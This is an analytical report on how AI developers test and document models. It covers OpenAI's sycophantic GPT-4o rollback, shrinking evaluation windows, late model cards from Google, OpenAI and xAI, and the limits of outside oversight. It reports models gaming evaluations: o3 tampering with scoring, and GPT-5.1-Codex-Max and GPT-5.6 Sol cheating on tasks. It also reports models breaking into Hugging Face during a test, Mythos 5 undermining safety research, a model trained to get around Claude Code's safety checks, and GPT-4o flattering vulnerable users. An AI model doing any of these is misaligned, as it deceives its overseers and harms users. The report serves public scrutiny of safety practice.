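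Usage figures have a similar weakness. The product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches it because returning users show that the product is useful. People may also return because they have become dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may simply have used it more, but the correlation means that a rise in daily use cannot count as evidence that a model is safe.

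OpenAI was under heavy pressure to increase the number of people using and paying for ChatGPT. That pressure influenced which numbers the company collected and trusted, but the Times account does not establish that anyone knowingly accepted harm to users for the sake of growth. OpenAI did not cite a shortage of testing time in either post-mortem, though that was the complaint about some of its other launches.

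### The rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

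The version it restored may have had a milder form of the same fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The March version had gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. (Another article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, says that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024.)

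The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The update was live for less than a week, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. OpenAI did not see the scale of the problem at the time because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Its monitoring after launch had much the same gap as its tests before launch. Users quickly reported flattery that annoyed them, but someone grateful for a chatbot's support has no reason to complain.

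### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. That commitment went further than adding a test, because the company would now consider warnings about faults it had no way to measure.

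OpenAI also planned to let some users try models in an optional "alpha" phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Which categories lasted

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, has a section on sycophancy. It gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. That is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but if the test scored answers in the same way, the model may partly have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic. The trials are somewhat better evidence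 because they used real conversations.

The sycophancy section did not become a regular part of OpenAI's system cards. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), from November, reports no sycophancy results, and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a later default model, has no section on the subject. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, Silberling (2026) wrote in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, so someone was presumably measuring it.

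OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future releases. The category covers signs that a user is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It is hard to grade, and clinicians who rated answers in this and related areas agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

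OpenAI could still release a model that scored worse in a tested category. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version before it, and OpenAI released it and promised to investigate. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of acceptable messages in simulated conversations fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, so the failure rate rose about sevenfold. OpenAI reported that the change was not statistically significant. This means that chance could explain the change, but it doesn't show that the model was equally safe.

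OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) acknowledges that a model did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test in August 2026. The company released it anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during trials with users. As in April 2025, a user trial helped to offset a warning, but this time OpenAI was checking the trial for harmful answers and not just for approval. The self-harm test also used deliberately difficult conversations, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

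Still, small trials are bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A trial with 100,000 messages would include about 50 of these. If the old model handled 5% of them badly and the new one 10%, the old model would give two or three bad answers on average and the new one five. That difference could easily be due to chance.

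A month later, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in the emotional reliance category, which OpenAI also included in its tests for users under 18.

### Whether a new category fixes the problem

Adding a test category after a failure is still useful, because OpenAI updates its models often and the test can be reused to catch the old fault if an update brings it back. The declines in emotional reliance and self-harm scores would have gone unnoticed without those tests. A well-chosen category can also catch related faults. A model that never flatters anyone could still discourage a lonely user from seeing friends, and a test for emotional reliance might detect that. Simulated conversations, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, also help because they can develop in ways that a fixed list of prompts cannot.

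The objection is that the next failure may be of a different kind. GPT-5.2 annoyed users with an overbearing tone and phrases such as "you're not broken", and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A test for flattery would probably not have caught this. According to Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken*, OpenAI acknowledged that such problems are unlikely to show up in benchmarks. There is no direct evidence that the tone was an overcorrection for GPT-4o's warmth.

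OpenAI also bases many of its tests on conversations that its existing models handled badly, so they measure progress on known faults well but are much less likely to reveal new ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI did test it on a sample resembling ordinary user traffic, but that test counted content that OpenAI's policies already disallowed.

Both answers are right, but about different failures. Adding a new category works well for a fault that is likely to return, while finding a fault that nobody has named takes people who can look for anything wrong and whose doubts can delay a launch. OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions is therefore its most general remedy, but also the hardest for outsiders to check. The company later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but system cards consist mostly of scores, so readers have little way of knowing how often it has overruled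 testers who thought a model felt off.

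## Testing time at OpenAI from GPT-4 to 2026

Two weeks before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing. The newspaper's eight sources worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which summarises the investigation, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but "just days" with newer models.

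### How long testers had

OpenAI does not publish how long it tests each model, so the available dates come mostly from system cards and outside evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists many of these dates. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked the results. The table combines that list with the Financial Times figure for GPT-4 and a Washington Post story about GPT-4o, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

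| Model | Release | Testers | Time they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks | 1 week |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
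| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing time dropped sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Since then it has ranged from six days to three weeks, with no clear trend. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most serious risks. Only GPT-5 comes close, since METR received it four weeks before launch and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

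The rows also measure different things. The week for GPT-4o covers only the tests for catastrophic risk. Outside red-teamers, who probe a model by hand for failures, had been testing versions of it for about ten weeks before launch. If GPT-4's six months consisted mainly of red-teaming, the comparable fall was from six months to about two and a half, which is still large but much smaller than a fall to one week.

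Some outside evaluators lacked long access even before then. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to any company's models since. If so, six days with o1-preview was an improvement for METR.

### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

The original GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders set a May launch date, and the safety team had to fit its work around that date. Three people told the Washington Post that some of the team felt pressure to rush, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

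A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a milder account, saying that one week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had practised for weeks and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to analyse the results. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

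That fallback was a sensible precaution because a bad result would not force the company to choose between missing its date and releasing a dangerous model. But it protected only against dangers that testers could find in a week. The team member said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

### The Financial Times investigation

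Eleven months later, the Financial Times heard similar complaints about o3, a model built for multi-step reasoning. Some testers had less than a week to test it. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," one of them said.

Other complaints were about which version OpenAI tested. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a former technical employee who called it "bad practice" to evaluate one version of a model and release another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was concerned about fine-tuned versions, which have had further training on specialised material. Testers can use fine-tuning to see how much a model could help with, for example, making a virus more transmissible. OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and Adler said the public deserved to know if it was not. A few days later OpenAI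 revised its framework, and Fortune reported Adler's criticism that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also defended its use of "near final" models in tests, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

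The system card for o3, which OpenAI published within days of the investigation, partly supports both sides. METR had 15 days, so not every outside tester had less than a week, but it tested earlier checkpoints. OpenAI also says that it gave outside assessors the final launch candidates. In those 15 days, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, where the goal was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

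### What testers do with more time

The best evidence that time matters comes from the Financial Times, whose sources said that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. Summaries of the newspaper's investigation don't name those capabilities. Testers in 2022 had few ready-made tests, so testers today might find the same capabilities in an afternoon. The example is therefore most relevant to dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

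A simple model illustrates how much difference testing time could make. If testers have the same small chance each day of finding a particular unknown capability, and finding it takes 60 days on average, their chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 11% after a week, 22% after 15 days and 95% after six months.

Some of the extra time goes into elicitation. OpenAI (2025) says in its GPT-4.5 system card that METR ran "quick experiments" using scaffolding optimised for another model, o1. Testers also have to learn how long to let a model work. METR found only a modest benefit from letting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, process more than 5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5's performance on cyber tasks was still rising at the institute's limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

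Reading transcripts also takes time, and it can change a result. METR ran an automated monitor over 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts at tasks. The monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating, and staff who read them confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time.

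SecureBio found in its transcripts of a protein design test that GPT-5.5 often said it could not help, suggested a safer alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task had asked for. A program that only counted refusals would have recorded these answers as safe. SecureBio's eight days of testing also included about 22 hours of open-ended conversation between the model and three scientists. The scientists found that harmless-sounding framings sometimes weakened the model's refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks. It remained unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

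New kinds of tests take even longer. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time. Trials with people are also slow, since someone has to recruit participants and, for biology, perhaps supervise them in a laboratory.

Testers need time to repeat their tests on the version the company will release. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that a two-week evaluation can leave little time for this. METR received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Unless labelled otherwise, the results in METR's published report date from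 after the bug notice.

SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed version of GPT-5.5, which differed slightly from the checkpoints it had tested. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly check the final configuration of the model's cyber safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its external red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

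### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's reply about automation is correct for much of the testing. The company ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early checkpoints, then ran a final set on the launched model. The last week before a launch is therefore only part of the testing, and automation makes it much easier to retest the final version. A thousand copies of a test can run at once, so a question bank that once took months to run might take hours.

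In the invented example above, testing would have to be about 26 times faster to fit six months of work into one week. That is easily achievable for multiple-choice questions, but much less plausible for inventing new attacks or working out why a model behaved strangely.

OpenAI chose not to have people red-team GPT-4.5 directly and instead reused two sets of prompts from red-teaming earlier models. Its reason was fair: the prompts were still difficult enough to be informative. GPT-4.5 answered safely on 51% of the first set. But testers had built that set against o3-mini, which answered safely on only 26% of it, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. Attacks seem to work best on the model that testers designed them for. If so, people attacking GPT-4.5 directly would probably have produced a set on which it scored below 51%.

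Calendar time can also be a poor measure when the tests are inadequate. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had unusually deep access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

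METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and evaluators have to build those well before a launch, so another week of running the same tasks would not have helped much. METR still concluded that Sol was unlikely to be far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The number of days alone is a weak measure of how thorough testing was. The hours of expert work, the number of attempts and the version tested would be more informative, but system cards seldom give all three. Automation doesn't help an outside evaluator test the final version if their access ends before it is ready.

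### Causes and consequences

Testers have clearly had less time than they had with GPT-4, but the evidence that competition is the reason is weaker. The Financial Times sources blamed the rush on competition from rivals such as Meta, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. One person testing o3 said, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." These people saw the effects of the schedule, but outside testers in particular may not know how OpenAI set it. The GPT-4o case is better evidence that a launch date determined the testing time, though the Post's account does not establish that OpenAI chose the date because of a competitor.

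Other explanations are possible. OpenAI now releases models more often (five of the eight in the table came out after January 2025), and a small update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But OpenAI may be releasing models more often because of competition.

OpenAI sometimes delays a release. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of the model's cyber ability. The company already had a reason for alarm in that case, so the delay is weaker evidence of how much time it allows for finding such reasons.

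There is even less evidence that short testing caused OpenAI to miss a danger. None of these accounts links a specific harm to short testing. More weeks of the same tests would not have caught the sycophantic update, since none of those tests measured sycophancy. More time might have helped the uneasy testers work out what felt off, but that is speculation. But a dangerous ability that nobody found before release may stay unknown until someone misuses it, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. GPT-4's late discoveries are the closest thing to direct evidence, since a one-week test would presumably have missed them.

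### Access that companies can withdraw

By July 2026 the complaints extended beyond OpenAI. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers across the industry had days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection with capped usage, so they could not run large evaluations before launch even when they had the staff.

Good tests were also becoming very expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

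Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought that the short periods, limited access and costly benchmarks all arose because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access and usage, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's list of public evaluation reports has no OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released several in between. The list doesn't explain the gap, which could be METR's own choice.

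OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on both of those models. METR says the staff were informally checking for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's unflattering findings about cheating suggest that it was not simply protecting its relationship with OpenAI. The greater danger may be that a company denies an overly critical evaluator access to its next model, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

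METR also depends on developers for facts. Its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, for example that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The American and British government institutes for AI safety were similarly cautious in their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They called their findings preliminary and partial, and said that nobody should take them as an indication that the model was safe to release.

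Some evaluators now think that testing should not concentrate on the period just before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. A week before Axios published its report, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Longer testing before release would not prevent such an incident, and without better isolation it might give a model more opportunities to cause one.

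METR has proposed studying a developer's internal incidents and whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. It could do this between launches, when there is no release deadline. Some evaluators have also begun working inside a developer. Both arrangements could give evaluators more time and better information, but both still require the company's permission.

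## Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models released before their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it the leader on common benchmarks, but did not publish a model card with it. Google published the first card 22 days after the release and results on dangerous capabilities nearly five weeks after it. Until then, people outside Google could not judge whether its testing had been thorough.

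On April 2 a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said there was no model card yet because the release was "experimental". She said Google was giving people limited access to collect their feedback and would publish the card at the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had already given the model to all of Gemini's hundreds of millions of free users.

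Waiting to document a model that is still changing makes some sense, but only if few people are using it. A model that never leaves the experimental stage might never get a model card. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to the index, Google released it only as an experimental model.

### What the first card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, had seven pages and a cover. Its only safety figures were five automated scores comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for example, the new model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. Google described the violation rates as low but didn't give them, so the rate could have fallen from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

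In the card, Google mentioned tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks, but gave no results and promised a report soon. It added the results on April 28, and they appear in the 17-page version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dated May 9. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold well below each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google thought a version released in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

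This was probably the most important safety result for the model, and it is unclear whether Google had it when releasing the model or publishing the first card. The April card listed the framework tests among activities "held prior to release". The May version omits the timing, though that may be only an editing change. Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google could therefore have released 2.5 based on the 2.0 results, before finishing the new tests.

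Google also revised some published results after rescoring the March model with improved tests. The model's advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 0.8 on image prompts and grew from 3.6 points to 7 on text prompts. Correcting a model card is good practice, but the card's first readers saw an image advantage about five times as large as the one Google later measured.

Outside testing came even later. Google told TIME that it gave the UK AI Security Institute access only after the March release. The full technical report published that summer, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that external testing concentrated on a preview version from May and did not cover the final model. The findings therefore describe neither the version Google released in March nor the final one. Testing after a release cannot inform the decision to release, but it can allow more time. The testers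 had "a number of weeks", which compares well with the time OpenAI gave its evaluators.

### Whether Google broke its promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about testing and transparency. On August 29, 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which they signed, argues that a model has been deployed if anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls the release. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

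*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Google has a partial defence on timing, because the passages of the Seoul commitments that Nolan and Kahn quote require public transparency, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, but set no deadline. The letter also doesn't mention the technical report, which Google had published by then.

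The complaint about outside testers is harder to answer. Companies that signed the commitments promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. It confirmed the UK institute's involvement to TIME only when the letter was about to be published, and named three other testers, including Apollo Research.

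Google had also made a more specific promise at the White House in 2023, to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to include results from tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. The April 16 card fell short of this promise. Google published the missing results 12 days later, so it evidently did not consider them too dangerous to disclose.

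Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be fast and dominant was lowering safety standards across the industry. Google had announced that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". The announcement is good evidence that Google was in a hurry to release the model, but not that the hurry shortened its tests.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

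OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and published no system card for it at all. Its spokesperson said the company would not write one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). No law then required a report. (Legal duties came later and featured in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.)

OpenAI's reason is partly convincing for dangerous capabilities. Its reasoning model o3, released with a card two days later, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so if o3 was below a threshold, GPT-4.1 probably was too. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan (2025) point out in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that outsiders could not know whether the improvement had taken GPT-4.1 past a threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below.

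The comparison with o3 is much less useful for refusals and jailbreaks, which depend heavily on how a developer trains each model. The security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated tests of GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser. It found the model three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI had reused safety instructions from its tests of GPT-4o, so some of the gap may be because they suited the older model better.

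A month after the launch, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that included results for GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes OpenAI calling these "a subset" of its safety results. The hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions, but not biological or cyber capability. OpenAI has since written cards for models that are not its most powerful, including one for GPT-5.5 Instant, published in May 2026, with sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and health.

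Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card or an explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for extra safeguards.

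They did, by xAI's own account. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, gives results from tests with the safeguards removed. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the version on xAI's website scored 71% and the version for developers 60%. Human experts scored 22.1%. Because of such results, xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. For about six weeks, then, the public had access to a model that outscored experts on a virology test, and outsiders knew neither the score nor what protections were in place. (TIME reported as late as August 29 that Grok 4 still had no safety report, so xAI may have posted the card after the date on it or drawn little attention to it.)

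The card is also poor evidence about xAI's decision in July, because it describes the system customers were using in August. After the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and xAI changed the model's instructions. According to the card, xAI relied mainly on such instructions to reduce deception and political bias. The card's results for those traits may therefore be better than any xAI had at release. The card does not establish when xAI switched on the weapons filters.

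### What outsiders can infer from a missing report

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought Google's first model card might be thin either because the company had not finished its tests or because it had finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Each explanation supports a different conclusion about a model, as does a third possibility, that a report arrives too late to help anyone.

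If a company has not run a test, outsiders can judge the risk only from similar models and from what users find. Companies rarely announce that they skipped a test, but Google did so for the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It repeated some of the cyber tests and entered "N/A" for biological and other weapons risks, AI research and deceptive alignment, because the March version had not reached the alert thresholds in those areas. Readers can at least assess this argument, which assumes the thresholds are low enough that a model below them could not reach a critical level within six weeks. That seems reasonable for a modest update, but less so for a much larger change.

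If a company has run tests but not published the results, what outsiders should infer depends on how promptly it usually publishes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have alarming results, and that developers publish on time for 90% of the other models but only half of the alarming ones. Fourteen reports will be missing, five of them for alarming models, so a missing report raises the chance of alarming results from 10% to about 36%. If developers instead publish late whatever the results, a missing report leaves the chance at 10%. Doshi essentially said that Google's delay had nothing to do with the results. But a company that is routinely late can also hide a bad result without anyone noticing.

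A statement that testing took place, like Hendrycks's, is slightly better than silence, because it is a factual claim that could embarrass the company if false. But it gives no information about how the model did, so Hendrycks's statement was compatible with Grok 4's virology scores.

A late report can't help people who have already used the model, and it may not show which tests came before the release, but it still lets outsiders check a company against its own rules. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes such a check of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released a week after publishing a new safety framework. The framework set a limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty, while the model's card reported 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. That may or may not be a good argument, but nobody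 outside xAI could have disputed it without the card.

### Longer reports

Missing model cards had become less common by late 2026, at least among the leading American developers. Google DeepMind's index includes a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, dated May 19, 2026, and one for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13. Reports have also grown longer. The Grok 4 card had about eight pages, while the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, has about 40 and includes sections on child safety and self-harm. Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages.

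In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, counted the pages that developers had written about different kinds of tests.

| Model | Length of report | Pages on general safety tests | Pages on severe risks | Pages on external tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | about 120 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
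| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | none listed |

A report's length is a poor guide to how much detail it gives on safety tests. DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's but had nothing on them. OpenAI wrote about eight pages on cyber capability and Google about three, but the institute rated Google's account as more detailed. Google had also released some of its tests for others to run. Meta mentioned cyber and weapons tests for Llama 4 but gave no figures.

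A long report can also omit a number that readers need to interpret its results. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73 on a set of AI research tasks, where 1 represents a good human solution, but it did not publish the score that would have triggered its alert. In the later technical report, Google explained only that it set the alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI to find these tasks especially easy. Readers therefore can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

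### Results that outsiders cannot check

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, examines a much longer document. Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, and others need very large amounts of computing power or model settings that the public can't use. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with a US export-control order.

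A result that nobody else can reproduce may still be correct, and there are good reasons to keep some tests private. Publishing questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and any published test may end up in the training data of later models. Google withholds some of its safety prompts even from the team that develops its models, so that the team cannot train the models for the test. An outside evaluator with confidential access could check such results without making the questions public, and few of the reasons Simula lists would prevent that.

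Simula also criticised the card's emphasis. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to study its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic disclosed both findings, but Simula thought it had placed them beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and whether test questions had leaked into training data.

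In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that in the company's long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, under a contract that lets them publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. This would help with omissions more than longer reports would, because the evaluators could see results that Anthropic had left out.

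Ball adds that a company can publish a finding where the people who need it are unlikely to look. Anthropic's researchers had described a model they deliberately trained to cheat. In one experiment, it tried to get around the safety checks in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in up to 86% of sessions. Ball found no warning in the tool's security guide that a model might do this. The researchers' normal comparison model tried it in no more than 2% of sessions, so the experiment is not evidence that Claude Code's users face a rate near 86%. But the guide asks users to review the model's commands for safety, and they could do that better if they knew which tricks to look for.

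## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over written release criteria

OpenAI published a report, called a system card, when it launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. A California law, SB 53, had made such promises legally binding a month earlier, so the group also accused the company of breaking the law, which OpenAI denied. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

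### Why OpenAI rated the model High

Under the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this category. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

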